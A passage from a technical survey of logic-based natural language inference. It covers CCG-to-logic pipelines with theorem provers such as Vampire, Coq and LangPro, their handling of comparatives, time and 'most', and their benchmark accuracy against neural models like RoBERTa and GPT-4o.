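3. The two men then differ at both θ and θ + δ. These degrees are exactly δ apart, but the premise requires less than δ. So Taro is heavy.

The axiom amounts to assuming that nobody's weight is close to the threshold. Some real person's weight will be close to it, and a text that gave such a weight and the threshold in kilograms would contradict the axiom. The assumption is harmless in test problems about two people with unspecified weights.

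The third change is for presuppositions, parts of a sentence's meaning that survive negation. "John knows that Bob ran" and "John does not know that Bob ran" both imply that Bob ran. Some Japanese comparatives behave in the same way. *Taro-wa Jiro izyoo-ni omoi* means that Taro is heavier than Jiro and presupposes that Jiro is heavy. Joining the two parts with ∧ would give the wrong result under negation, because "not both" leaves open that Jiro is light. Mikami and colleagues instead keep a pair of formulas:

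⟨∃d(heavy(taro, d) ∧ ¬heavy(jiro, d)), heavy(jiro, θ)⟩

Negation applies only to the first formula. The system joins the two formulas with ∧ just before it calls Vampire, so the prover can derive that Jiro is heavy from either the positive or the negative sentence.

The Japanese system, ccg-jcomp, captures one kind of reading that the English system, ccgcomp, misses in FraCaS-245. It gives "Taro bought a more expensive book than Hanako" the same formula as "Taro bought a more expensive book than Hanako bought" by marking this use of *yori* in the tree and giving it a separate template.

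But the list of axioms for ccg-jcomp has no counterpart to (sup). Without one, "Taro is 5 kg heavier than Jiro" does not entail "Taro is heavier than Jiro", since both men could be infinitely heavy.

Mikami and colleagues describe two errors in detail. The first involves the Japanese version of "ITEL won more orders than the APCOM contract", which should entail that ITEL won the APCOM contract. The phrase after "than" refers to one of the things ITEL won, not to a competitor. The 2019 English system failed on the same sentence. The second involves *magatte-i-ru* ("is bent"), a verb form that behaves like an adjective. The system treats it as a verb, so its type does not fit the template for *yori* and the system produces no formula.

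### Events in time

Tense also involves comparison, with times in place of degrees. Sugimoto and Yanaka (2022), in *Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Temporal Order based on Japanese CCG*, describe a system for inferences about the order of events. It uses typed first-order logic with a type for intervals, which are stretches of time. A sentence relates the time of an event to two intervals, the time of speaking s and the time under discussion r. With the event written as elsewhere, "Taro came" is:

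∃e(come(e) ∧ subj(e) = taro ∧ time(e) ⊆ r ∧ r < s)

The coming falls within r, and r ends before s begins. For "Taro is coming", r > s replaces r < s.

Tense in a Japanese subordinate clause can be relative to the main clause. The Japanese for "I swam before Taro came" has "come" in the non-past form, although both events are in the past, because Taro had not yet come at the time of the swim. The formula therefore places Taro's coming in an interval t with t > r, where r is the time of the swim and r < s.

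Dates become integers, in the order year, month, day and hour. April 3 without a year is 40300, so the prover can order dates by comparing numbers. It also needs axioms about intervals, for example that if A is before B and B is before C, then A is before C. The computer scientist James Allen distinguished 13 possible relations between two intervals, and an earlier Japanese system had 169 axioms for them. Sugimoto and Yanaka merged six relations into their nearest neighbours, which left seven relations and 49 axioms. They then added 30 axioms for particular expressions and for the time of speaking. Because of the merger, the system can no longer tell whether an interval ends exactly when the next begins or long before, which it would need to do to interpret "soon after".

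Even with fewer axioms, some proofs were too slow. Sugimoto and Yanaka allow Vampire up to 300 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the main search in ccgcomp. The slowest proofs were tests for contradiction, where the prover has to derive the negation of the hypothesis. Negating the whole formula made it more complex and slowed the proof, so the system instead swaps *izen* ("before") and *ikou* ("after") in the hypothesis. To test whether the premises contradict "The shop closed after Tuesday", for example, it tries to prove "The shop closed before Tuesday".

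The exchanged sentence is not a true negation, because a shop can close once before Tuesday and again after it, and because *izen* includes the named day itself. The shortcut suits the test problems, which seem to assume a single event. In one problem, a grocery store closed before Monday in the premise and after Tuesday in the hypothesis, and the given answer is "no". In strict logic, that pair would be neutral unless another premise ruled out a second closing.

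Separate systems still handle comparison and time. Mikami and colleagues removed all problems about tense and aspect from their test of ccg-jcomp. Sugimoto and Yanaka's system could not solve a problem in which Jones revised a contract before Smith did, because the Japanese for "before" in that sentence contains the comparative word *yori*, and the system has no analysis of comparatives.

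## What is gained and lost by using a richer logic than first-order?

In higher-order logic, a predicate can take other predicates or whole statements as its arguments. "Most boys ran" then needs neither groups nor degrees:

most(λx.boy(x), λx.run(x))

In a richer logic, *most* relates the property of being a boy to the property of having run, as in Barwise and Cooper's analysis. "John thinks that Mary smokes" can be written as think(john, smoke(mary)), which Bos had to replace with a longer formula about possible worlds. The formulas are shorter and closer to what linguists write, but proofs are harder to automate.

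### Reasoning with "most" in Coq

*Higher-order logical inference with compositional semantics* (Mineshima, Martínez-Gómez and colleagues, 2015) describes an early version of ccg2lambda that builds higher-order formulas from C&C's trees. The prover is Coq (since renamed Rocq). A person normally directs each proof in Coq, so the system instead runs a fixed series of tactics automatically.

Coq has no built-in knowledge of "most". Mineshima and colleagues supply it with three axioms, in which F, G and H stand for any predicates:

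| Property | Axiom | What "Most boys ran" then entails |
|---|---|---|
| Existential import | ∀F∀G(most(F, G) → ∃x(F(x) ∧ G(x))) | "Some boy ran" |
| Conservativity | ∀F∀G(most(F, G) → most(F, λx.(F(x) ∧ G(x)))) | "Most boys are boys who ran" |
| Monotonicity | ∀F∀G∀H(most(F, G) → (∀x(G(x) → H(x)) → most(F, H))) | "Most boys moved" |

The last inference takes three steps:

1. The premise is most(boy, run), and a word axiom states that whoever runs moves: ∀x(run(x) → move(x)).
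2. With *boy* for F, *run* for G and *move* for H, the monotonicity axiom becomes most(boy, run) → (∀x(run(x) → move(x)) → most(boy, move)).
3. Step 1 supplies both conditions, so most(boy, move) follows.

No axiom allows a change to the first predicate, and none should. In FraCaS-074, "Most Europeans can travel freely within Europe" does not entail the same claim about most Europeans who are resident outside Europe, because those living abroad may be a small and untypical group.

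The axioms capture only part of the meaning of "most". All three are also true of "some", so the prover can derive from "most" only what would also hold for "some". It cannot conclude from "Most boys ran" and "Most boys sang" that at least one boy did both. Nor can it derive "At least half of the boys ran" from "Most boys ran", which ccgcomp can do with its first-order encoding. Higher-order logic could define "most" exactly, by saying that most boys ran if there is no way to match each boy who ran with a different boy who did not. Mineshima and colleagues instead listed common inference patterns. This keeps the proofs short, but each further pattern needs another axiom.

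Verbs such as "know" and "manage" each need one axiom. For "know" it is ∀x∀P(know(x, P) → P), where P stands for any statement. "Fail" has a similar axiom that ends in ¬P. "Might", "believe" and "hope" have none, so the prover cannot conclude, for example, that what John believes is true. The logic also distinguishes a statement from its truth value, because otherwise anyone who believed one true statement would believe every true statement.

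Mineshima and colleagues tested the system on six of the nine FraCaS sections, leaving out anaphora, ellipsis and temporal reference. They compared it with Nutcracker, Bos's first-order system:

| Section | Nutcracker | Higher-order system | Gain in points | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 32% | 68% | 36 | 22 |
| Attitudes | 46% | 77% | 31 | 13 |
| Quantifiers | 53% | 77% | 24 | 74 |
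| Plurals | 52% | 67% | 15 | 33 |
| Comparatives | 45% | 48% | 3 | 31 |
| Verbs | 62% | 62% | 0 | 8 |
| All six | 50% | 69% | 19 | 181 |

Both systems score below the majority baseline of 61% on comparatives. Not all of the other gaps come from the logic, because Nutcracker reached the 30-second time limit on 57 problems and the higher-order system never did. Nutcracker averaged 11.23 seconds per problem and the higher-order system averaged 3.72, but Nutcracker also ran a model builder.

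Switching off the higher-order rules within the same system gives a cleaner comparison. Accuracy fell from 69% to 59%, while the average time fell only from 3.72 to 3.46 seconds. With the rules, the system therefore solved about 18 more problems and took about a quarter of a second longer per problem on average. Mineshima and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the parser and point out that FraCaS was not unseen test data.

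### LangPro and natural logic

Researchers in natural logic look for rules of inference that apply to formulas resembling ordinary sentences. MacCartney and Manning's NatLog turns the premise into the hypothesis by a sequence of edits, such as replacing "doves" with "birds". It assigns a logical relation to each edit and combines these relations into an answer. A 2008 version solved 98% of the single-premise quantifier problems in FraCaS. But the method cannot combine several premises, as many FraCaS problems require.

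LangPro, which Abzianidze (2015), in *A Tableau Prover for Natural Logic and Language*, introduced, keeps the sentence-like formulas but adds a full proof method. Its formula for "Not all birds fly" is:

not all bird fly

This lambda term applies *all* to two predicates and contains no ∀, ∧ or ¬. The system obtains such terms from CCG trees by discarding the direction of the slashes, repairing common parser errors, and moving phrases such as "every dog" to positions that give them scope. One repair turns "nobody" into "no person", so the prover doesn't need separate rules for "nobody".

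LangPro's proofs are tableaux. A tableau, like a resolution proof, starts by assuming that the premises are true and the hypothesis is false. The prover then breaks these formulas into smaller ones to look for a countermodel. If there are several ways to make a formula true or false, the tableau splits into branches, one for each. A branch closes when it contains a contradiction. If every branch closes, no countermodel exists and the entailment holds.

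The proof that "Not all birds fly" entails "Some bird does not fly" begins as follows (without steps that only rearrange the terms):

| No. | Term | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not all bird fly | true | premise |
| 2 | some bird (not fly) | false | hypothesis, assumed false |
| 3 | all bird fly | false | 1 and the rule for "not" |
| 4 | bird(c) | true | 3: some individual, called c, is a counterexample |
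| 5 | fly(c) | false | 3: the same individual |

Line 2 means that nothing is both a bird and flightless. For c, this can be so in two ways, and the tableau splits:

- **First branch:** bird(c) is false. This contradicts line 4, so the branch closes.
- **Second branch:** "not fly" is false of c, so fly(c) is true. This contradicts line 5, so the branch closes.

The inference is simple, but Abzianidze points out that NatLog's edits cannot capture it.

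To test for contradiction, LangPro builds a second tableau that starts with both sentences true. If neither tableau closes, the answer is neutral. The version in *LangPro* (Abzianidze, 2017) also answers "neutral" if both close, which stops contradictory premises from proving everything.

That version has about 80 rules. A quarter of them come from the logician Reinhard Muskens, who devised the tableau method for natural logic in 2010, and Abzianidze wrote the others while studying development problems from FraCaS and SICK. Some rules use monotonicity directly. A list of about 20 words records, for example, that "every" allows a more specific noun and a more general verb, so with the right word relations, "Every person who moves smirks" entails "Each man who dances smiles". LangPro also handles adverbs without events by storing "in Paris" in a list of modifiers beside the verb.

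The prover is fast despite its richer logic. Once the problems are parsed, it takes 3.5 seconds to process 100 SICK problems on a machine with eight processors. This speed requires a limit of 50 rule applications per tableau, but the prover still finds 97.4% of the proofs it finds with a limit of 1,600.

### Few false proofs, many missed ones

On the SICK test problems, the 2015 version of LangPro had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 58.1%. *Solving Textual Entailment with the Theorem Prover for Natural Language* (Abzianidze, 2020) reports a precision of 97.7% and a recall of 61.0% for a later version that accepts a proof based on either C&C's or EasyCCG's trees. At that precision, about 30 of the later version's roughly 1,330 definite answers were wrong.

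On the quantifier section of FraCaS, LangPro solved 85% of the 74 problems with the C&C parser and 81% with EasyCCG. With C&C, its precision was 100%, and all its errors were missed proofs. With EasyCCG, it produced three false proofs, two of them because it read a restrictive clause as an aside. It took "Most Europeans who are resident in Europe" to mean "Most Europeans, who are resident in Europe". Abzianidze had developed the rules on these problems, so the scores indicate what the logic can express, not how well the system would do on new text.

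Around 80% of LangPro's false proofs on SICK come from word senses or doubtful labels. LangPro accepts a relation between two words if it holds for any of their senses, so it proves that a person folding a sheet is folding a piece of paper, even though it may be a bed sheet. The labels are also sometimes inconsistent. For example, SICK labels "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is not playing a guitar" as a contradiction, but labels the corresponding pair about a couple looking at a map as neutral.

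Strictly, neither pair is contradictory, because one man may be playing while another is not. LangPro can still prove a contradiction because it treats phrases that occur in both sentences as fixed units, so "a man" refers to the same man each time. SICK's annotators usually made the same assumption, but the shortcut fails if one sentence has "a person" instead of "a man".

A few false proofs come from scope errors. LangPro found a contradiction between "A man with no hat is sitting on the ground" and a sentence about a man with a backwards hat. Its formula gave "no hat" scope over the whole first sentence, which then meant that no man with a hat is sitting on the ground. The logic can express the correct reading, but the types LangPro takes from the grammar did not allow "no hat" to take scope inside its own phrase.

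To explain LangPro's missed proofs, Abzianidze drew 200 SICK training problems at random and examined those it had wrongly labelled neutral. In about half of these, LangPro lacked a fact about words, such as that a hedgehog is a small animal. In a quarter, it lacked a tableau rule, such as one linking "a container made of plastic" to "a plastic container". Doubtful labels and parsing errors accounted for the rest in roughly equal parts. A richer logic does not help with the largest group, and the second group required rules that someone still had to write.

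### Learning facts from open branches

The learning version of LangPro uses unfinished proofs to fill some of the gaps in its word knowledge. Suppose the premise is "A hedgehog is being cradled by a boy" and the hypothesis is that a young person is holding a small animal. WordNet can supply the facts that boys are persons and hedgehogs are animals, but two branches of the tableau stay open, one in which the boy is not young and one in which the hedgehog is not small. The axioms "every boy is young" and "every hedgehog is small" would close them.

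*Learning as Abduction* describes how the system collects such candidates from training problems labelled as entailments or contradictions. It discards candidates that conflict with WordNet or with the sentences, keeps the others only if they improve accuracy on the training data, and prefers the smallest set. Searching all combinations would take too long, so the system considers only sets of relations that close every open branch in the same way. It therefore cannot solve the hedgehog problem, whose two branches need different facts.

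| LangPro with three parsers, on SICK | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without learned relations | 97.6% | 62.2% | 83.0% |
| With learned relations | 94.3% | 67.9% | 84.4% |

The system learned 312 relations from one parser's trees, and Abzianidze checked them by hand. Only 27% were correct, while 29% were wrong, 29% had the right words in the wrong order, and 16% held only in some contexts. One wrong relation, that every dog is a bulldog, came from a doubtful label in SICK, which labels brushing "the dog" and not brushing "a bull dog" as a contradiction.

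These relations raise accuracy partly because SICK's training and test problems use similar words and situations. They would be much less reliable as general knowledge. The learned relations don't replace WordNet, since removing WordNet lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in cross-validation on the training data.

Still, the loss of precision is small compared with that of the earlier method for learning phrase axioms in ccg2lambda. *Learning as Abduction* reports that the earlier method extracted 9,445 axioms from the same training data and raised accuracy by 1.2 points, but lowered precision by 12.9 points.

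### A French pipeline

Skandalis, Abzianidze and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI for Natural Language Inference in French*, use LangPro with a different grammar and a neural network:

1. DeepGrail, a supertagger based on the French language model CamemBERT, gives each word a grammatical category. It is right for 96.1% of words.
2. GrailLight, a parser for type-logical grammar, combines the categories. In this relative of CCG, a category is a logical formula and a parse is a proof, so the parser can read the sentence's lambda term from the proof.
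3. A conversion step makes the French terms resemble English ones.
4. LangPro searches for a proof.

The third step lets LangPro reuse its English rules. For "Il n'y a pas de femme qui danse" ("There is no woman dancing"), it joins "pas de" into a single quantifier, replaces this with "no", and marks "ne" as empty. LangPro can then prove that the sentence contradicts "Une femme danse" ("A woman is dancing").

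On the French translation of the SICK test problems, the system's precision was 96.8% and its accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 57% for always answering "neutral". These figures imply that it found only about a third of the entailments and contradictions. Skandalis and colleagues call the results comparable to those for English, where accuracy is 84.4%, provided that the French system is given more word knowledge. But adding relations from the French lexical network JeuxDeMots produced only 52 more proofs among about 4,400 training problems. They plan to test a much larger edition of the network.

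The best of seven neural models tested on the same French problems reached 66.9%. Those models were trained on other datasets, whereas LangPro had learned word relations from the French SICK training labels, which gave it an advantage in the comparison.

Machine translation also adds errors. It rendered both "trekking" and "hiking" as "marche" ("walks"), which made a neutral pair look like a contradiction. Coverage is no longer a serious problem on SICK, because letting the supertagger propose several categories for uncertain words raised the share of parsed sentences from 93% to 99%. The share is 94% on XNLI, which has more varied text, and a completed parse may still be wrong.

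### Nouns as types

Type theory offers another rich logic. In most of the systems so far, all ordinary individuals have one type and *man* is a predicate that is true of some of them. Chatzikyriakidis and Luo (2014), in *Natural Language Inference in Coq*, instead make *man* and *human* types, and declare the first a subtype of the second. "A man talks" becomes:

∃m : man. talk(m)

Any object of type *man* can now be used wherever the logic requires a human. "Some man runs" therefore entails "Some human runs" without a separate axiom for the proof search to find. The types also exclude some odd sentences. If *walk* applies only to animals and a ham sandwich belongs to the type *food*, "The ham sandwich walks" cannot be translated into a formula.

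An adjective can form a new type. A "handsome man" is a pair whose first part is a man and whose second part is a proof that he is handsome. One FraCaS problem is whether any delegate finished a report on time, given that some Irish delegates did. In Coq, the user assumes an Irish delegate x who finished on time and offers x as the delegate that the hypothesis requires. Coq accepts this because *Irish delegate* is a subtype of *delegate*.

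Chatzikyriakidis and Luo did not build a complete inference system, since they had no parser and wrote the formulas by hand. At first they also directed the proofs step by step, but they later wrote tactics that complete all their examples. Some of these tactics still need a hint, such as which definition to unfold. One advantage of working by hand is that the user can see exactly where a failed proof got stuck.

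The Japanese system of Tomita and colleagues goes further, with a parser and an automated prover, wani, for a related type theory. Hinari Daido, one of its developers, has since reported that a neural network can effectively guide proof search in such a theory when the proofs are complex, but that it slightly slowed the search on simpler proofs.

### Encodings or hand-written rules?

Haruta and colleagues chose first-order logic because it is faster and because they think the hand-coded rules of higher-order provers are hard to scale up. They add that the type-theoretic systems are not fully automated, partly because higher-order logic has no decision procedure (a method that always halts with the right answer).

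Neither first-order nor higher-order logic has a decision procedure, so the last point is not a difference between them. Higher-order logic, in its standard interpretation, also has no proof method guaranteed to find every valid inference, but ccgcomp loses that guarantee too when it adds integers.

Searches are likely to be slower in higher-order logic. To use the monotonicity axiom for "most", a prover has to choose predicates for F, G and H. It can choose *boy*, *run* or any predicate it can build from them, such as "boy who ran or did not sing". First-order unification finds the most general match directly, but in higher-order logic there may be infinitely many matches, with none more general than the rest.

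Mineshima and colleagues' best reply is that sentences rarely require this general search. Most steps in their proofs are first-order, and a few axioms with tailored tactics handle the rest. Their timings on FraCaS and LangPro's speed on SICK support this. Neither result applies to problems that need an axiom or rule nobody has written.

But the first-order approach also depends on hand-written material, such as ccgcomp's tree-editing rules, word entries and axioms for degrees. It doesn't require hand-written proof rules, because Vampire supplies them. Those rules contain nothing about English, and Vampire's developers improve them for other users.

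The scores show no clear advantage for the richer logics. On FraCaS, the first-order system ccgcomp reaches 99% on quantifiers, 90% on comparatives and 92% on attitudes, compared with 77%, 48% and 77% for Mineshima and colleagues' higher-order system. This gap is weak evidence about the logics themselves, because ccgcomp is seven years newer, combines three parsers and repairs their trees with FraCaS in mind. But ccgcomp's scores do show that a first-order encoding can handle most of these problems. On SICK, where few problems involve words like "most", ccgcomp's 82% is almost the same as the 83% for LangPro without learned relations.

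General higher-order provers have also improved since Haruta and colleagues made their argument. Vampire now accepts higher-order problems and won the higher-order division of the 2026 prover championship. A system could therefore send it most(boy, run) directly, along with the axioms for "most", and would not need tactics written for Coq. The systems described here that use Vampire still give it first-order formulas, so they don't show how well this would work on ordinary sentences.

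## How accurate are these systems beside neural models?

Two experiments have tested a pipeline of CCG parsing and the Vampire theorem prover against neural models on the same problems, and the pipeline scored higher in both. Haruta and colleagues compared their system, ccgcomp, with RoBERTa in 2022, and Mikami and colleagues compared ccg-jcomp with GPT-4o in 2025. Both neural models are now old, and the logic-based systems had advantages that are not reflected in the headline scores.

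### ccgcomp and RoBERTa

RoBERTa is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text before researchers fine-tune it, or train it further, for a particular task. Haruta and colleagues tested a version fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of labelled sentence pairs. This version was not trained on any of the five datasets in the test. For MED and HANS, which have only two labels, ccgcomp answered "yes" if it found a proof and "unknown" otherwise.

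| Test set | Problems | Majority baseline | RoBERTa | ccgcomp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS, quantifiers | 73 | 49% | 73% | 99% |
| FraCaS, adjectives | 22 | 41% | 45% | 95% |
| FraCaS, comparatives | 31 | 61% | 52% | 90% |
| FraCaS, attitudes | 13 | 62% | 69% | 92% |
| MED, no word knowledge needed | 498 | 58% | 57% | 97% |
| MED, word knowledge needed | 691 | 63% | 55% | 92% |
| SICK | 4,927 | 57% | 56% | 82% |
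| HANS, entailments | 15,000 | – | 100% | 98% |
| HANS, non-entailments | 15,000 | – | 56% | 83% |
| CAD | 257 | 43% | 58% | 92% |

ccgcomp solved about 133 of the 139 problems in the four FraCaS sections, and RoBERTa solved about 88. Many of RoBERTa's errors involve numbers or opposites. Given the premises that John is 5 cm taller than Bob and that Bob is 170 cm tall, it labeled the hypothesis that John is 175 cm tall "unknown". It classified "Exactly seven students smiled" as contradicting "At most nine students smiled". It also failed a SICK problem that requires little more than the fact that a puppy is a dog.

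The HANS scores are consistent with the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues suspected. RoBERTa accepted every true entailment, but also 44% of the false ones, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. Its overall accuracy was 78%, compared with about 90% for ccgcomp.

On four rows of the table, RoBERTa scored below the majority baseline, which is the score a program would get by always giving the most common answer. This suggests that the model was working outside its training, and it makes the table poor evidence of what neural networks can learn. Haruta and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that effective training data for comparatives, numerals and quantifiers is hard to generate.

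One result in their comparison supports the reply. Yanaka and colleagues had added about 36,000 monotonicity problems to the MultiNLI training data of BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa. BERT's accuracy rose from 58% to 68% on the MED problems that need word knowledge but fell from 56% to 54% on the others, so a large amount of targeted training helped only a little. However, this is a single experiment with a model from 2019, and neural models do much better on SICK, which has its own training set.

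### ccg-jcomp and GPT-4o

The Japanese experiment used the 71 problems in the comparatives section of JSeM that do not concern tense or aspect. Mikami and colleagues also replaced words such as "may" with a negation, because ccg-jcomp has no analysis of modality. They counted crashes as wrong answers.

The comparison included GPT-4o and two sizes of Swallow, an open Japanese language model. Each model had to choose among the Japanese words for entailment, contradiction and neutral, without seeing any solved examples. The prompt had six versions, one for each order of the three words.

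| System | Mean accuracy | Range over six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ccg-jcomp | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 75% to 79% |
| Swallow 70B | 71.2% | 65% to 79% |
| Always "yes" | 59.2% | – |
| Swallow 8B | 54.9% | 23% to 65% |

Changing the order of three words changed the smaller Swallow model's accuracy by more than 40 points. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less, but it still made some elementary mistakes, such as inferring from "PC-6082 is faster than ITEL-XZ" that PC-6082 is fast. It also rarely solved presupposition problems, which ccg-jcomp has a dedicated mechanism to handle.

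ccg-jcomp solved about five more problems than GPT-4o, 60 against 55. GPT-4o also solved at least two that ccg-jcomp failed, the ones about the APCOM contract and the bent stick. If those were the only two, ccg-jcomp alone solved about seven. Two equally good systems would produce a seven-to-two split, or a more uneven one, about 18% of the time. If the systems disagreed on more problems, a gap of at least five would arise by chance even more often.

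Mikami and colleagues acknowledge that a few solved examples might have helped the language models, especially with presupposition, but they had too few problems to spare any. They ran the models in May 2025 and did not test any reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, although these were already available.

### Neural models with SICK training

SICK has about 4,500 training pairs. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) reports results for a BERT model fine-tuned on them, with separate figures for test pairs whose labels were kept and changed in a later re-annotation. BERT was right on 88.7% of the pairs with unchanged labels.

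Other figures in the same comparison imply that the re-annotation changed roughly one label in nine. BERT's accuracy on the whole original test set must therefore be between 79% and 88%, and is probably in the mid-80s, because a model trained on the old labels will tend to reproduce them. That estimate is 30 points above the RoBERTa score in Haruta and colleagues' table and probably a little above ccgcomp's 82%. Consistent with this, a RoBERTa model reached 98% when the neutral pairs were removed and it only had to tell entailment from contradiction.

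SLITE, a classifier built by Torres-Moreno and colleagues, scores 83% on SICK without a large network, formulas or proofs. It computes 17 measurements for each sentence pair and combines them by logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Some measurements record whether the things mentioned in the hypothesis match, generalise, narrow or oppose those in the premise. Others compare the numerical representations of the words. SLITE's score is a reason to doubt that ccgcomp's 82% on SICK demonstrates much logical ability, although SLITE, unlike ccgcomp, needs the labelled training pairs.

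### How much a default answer earns

Answering "neutral" by default is a large help on SICK, because 2,790 of the 4,906 test pairs in Torres-Moreno and colleagues' version of the set are neutral. If a system never finds a false proof, its accuracy on these pairs is:

accuracy = 57% + 43% × (share of entailments and contradictions that it proves)

An accuracy of 82% therefore requires proofs for only about 58% of the entailments and contradictions.

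The effect is strongest on the non-entailment half of HANS, where a program that could parse no sentences would score 100%. ccgcomp's 83% there is meaningful only because the system also proves 98% of the real entailments. ccgcomp's lead over RoBERTa on this half would have been larger if it had used only EasyCCG's trees.

Answering "neutral" whenever no proof is found helps a system much less on the small expert-made sets. Neutral problems make up 30% of both CAD and the 71 JSeM problems, so a system must find actual proofs to score high on either set.

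Systems with equal accuracy can also make very different errors, which their accuracy scores don't show. The 2020 version of LangPro and SLITE both score about 83% on SICK. LangPro finds 61% of the entailments and contradictions, and just over 2% of its definite answers are wrong. SLITE finds 79% of the entailments and 78% of the contradictions, but 23% of its "entailment" answers and 15% of its "contradiction" answers are wrong. LangPro would suit someone who wants to act only on reliable inferences, and SLITE someone who wants to miss as few as possible.

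### Disputed labels

All these scores depend on the labels being right. *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes an annotation experiment on a small part of SICK that revealed several problems with the annotators' guidelines and others with the task itself. In *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023) discuss growing evidence that people disagree about inference for reasons that better guidelines may not remove.

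They also re-annotated SICK in two ways, once for strictly logical inference and once for common sense. Torres-Moreno and colleagues collected scores on the new labels:

| System | Original labels | Logic labels | Common-sense labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLITE | 82.8% | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| GKR4NLI | 78.5% | 78.4% | 77.5% |
| MonaLog | 77.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% |
| ccg2lambda with EasyCCG | – | 76.3% | 74.4% |
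| ccg2lambda with C&C | – | 75.6% | 74.0% |
| LangPro | – | 75.5% | 74.0% |

MonaLog is a natural-logic system that replaces words in the premise according to monotonicity, and GKR4NLI compares graphs of the concepts in the two sentences.

Logic-based systems scored lower on the labels that follow logic more strictly than on the original SICK labels. MonaLog lost three points, and LangPro scored 75.5%, compared with 81% to 84% for its various versions on the original labels. One possible reason is that the developers of some of these systems had studied SICK problems and adapted their rules to the annotators' habits. LangPro, for example, assumes that "a man" is the same man in both sentences.

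A different correction had the opposite effect, raising MonaLog's score from 77.2% to 81.7%. MonaLog's developers reviewed 409 proposed label changes, many of them to pairs that annotators had marked as a contradiction in one direction but not the other. Contradiction is symmetric in logic, so at least one label in each such pair is wrong. The result is weaker evidence because the developers corrected the labels themselves. Still, changing the labels moves a logic-based system's score by three to five points in either direction, which is more than the difference between ccgcomp, LangPro and ccg2lambda on the original set. SICK scores are therefore not a sound basis for ranking those three.

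Neural models also have trouble with the disputed pairs, where the logic labels differ from the original ones. Trained on the original labels, BERT unsurprisingly agreed with the logic labels on only 20.1% of these pairs. Training on the logic labels raised its agreement to only 29.4%, below the 33% expected from random guessing, while SLITE's rose from 24.8% to 50.8%. BERT had apparently not learned what distinguishes these pairs.

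### Problems that both sides had seen

FraCaS has been public since 1996, and ccgcomp's developers wrote rules for adjectives that occur in it. However, they also report results without their final corrections for mistagged words, and there ccgcomp still solves about 128 of 139 problems, 40 more than RoBERTa. On CAD, the developers' own dataset, a fairer comparison leaves out ccgcomp's rules for implicatures. This lowers its lead over RoBERTa from 34 points to 24 (82% against 58%).

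The selection of problems matters more than these late corrections. The four FraCaS sections in the test contain 139 of the 346 problems, and ccgcomp does not handle several of the other sections, such as those on tense. Even solving 133 of the 139 would amount to only 38% of the full set. The JSeM problems went through a similar selection, and many of ccg-jcomp's word entries are for the constructions that remain.

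MED and HANS are better evidence, because other researchers made them and they are much larger. But the MED result also covers only part of the set, the 1,189 of 5,382 problems that are about quantifiers, according to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026). The same study includes a rule-based tagger with an easier job than ccgcomp, since it only determines whether a position in a sentence allows a more general or a more specific expression. After two rounds of revision against MED, the tagger agreed with MED's classification on 88% of the problems. The rest of MED may therefore be harder for hand-written rules than the quantifier problems ccgcomp solved.

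Language models have a similar problem, called contamination. Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), who tested 95 language models on the French benchmark *COLE*, consider it highly probable that the models' training text included parts of the public test sets. A model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Unlike a developer's rules, this exposure leaves nothing for an outsider to inspect. It affects FraCaS, SICK, HANS and JSeM, since all four were on the web before the current models were trained.

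### Open-domain text

The results are very different on sets that use ordinary text. Torres-Moreno and colleagues describe fine-tuned Transformers as the state of the art on virtually all entailment benchmarks, including large ones such as SNLI and MultiNLI. Researchers rarely report results for logic-based systems on those two. The best-documented attempts on real-world text used the RTE sets, where the provers found few proofs. If Nutcracker had answered "yes" to the pairs it could prove and "no" to the rest, its accuracy on RTE-2 and RTE-3 would have been about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

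On the French version of RTE-3, which has three possible answers instead of two, Beauchemin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 scored 82.9%, GPT-5 82.5% and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, 87.3%. None of them had specific training for the task or saw solved examples. The languages and labels differ, so a precise comparison with Nutcracker isn't possible, but a gap of about 30 points leaves little doubt that the language models are more accurate.

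Part of this advantage comes from the looser definition of entailment in the RTE sets, which favors language models because they have learned what is probable from a great deal of text. High scores on open-domain sets also do not prove careful reasoning. Researchers have found that neural models can exploit accidental regularities in the training data, and some have questioned whether SNLI is an adequate measure of inference. These objections explain why neural scores may be too high, but they do not make the provers any more accurate.

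### Sending each problem to the better system

Since provers produce few false positives and neural models miss fewer entailments, several researchers have combined the two. Hy-NLI, a 2020 system by Kalouli, Richard Crouch and Valeria de Paiva, sends semantically complex problems to a symbolic component, GKR4NLI, and simple ones to a neural network, either BERT or XLNet. It classifies problems as complex or simple using a graph of the contexts in each sentence, such as the scope of a negation.

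The choice of route is the weak point, as the HANS results in Haruta and colleagues' comparison illustrate:

| System | HANS, entailments | HANS, non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| GKR4NLI alone | 84% | 59% |
| Hy-NLI with BERT | 84% | 54% |
| Hy-NLI with XLNet | 83% | 25% |
| ccgcomp | 98% | 83% |

On the HANS non-entailments, Hy-NLI did worse than its symbolic component alone. With XLNet as the neural component, it accepted three quarters of the invalid inferences. This is probably because many HANS sentences contain no negation or other obvious sign of complexity, so Hy-NLI sent them to the neural network, which wrongly predicted entailment from the overlap in words. HANS is an especially severe test for a system that routes problems by such surface features, because it was designed to include problems that look easy but are hard.

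Another design runs the symbolic system first and consults BERT only when the answer is "neutral", which often means that the symbolic system couldn't reach a decision. On corrected versions of SICK, this raised MonaLog's accuracy from 81.7% to 86.0% and GKR4NLI's from 82.1% to 84.8%. Torres-Moreno and colleagues tried it with SLITE and gained almost nothing (half a point on the original labels). SLITE learns from examples when to answer "neutral", instead of using it as a default, so BERT has fewer errors to correct. The results on corrected labels don't include BERT's accuracy alone, so it is unclear how much the symbolic system contributes to the combined result.

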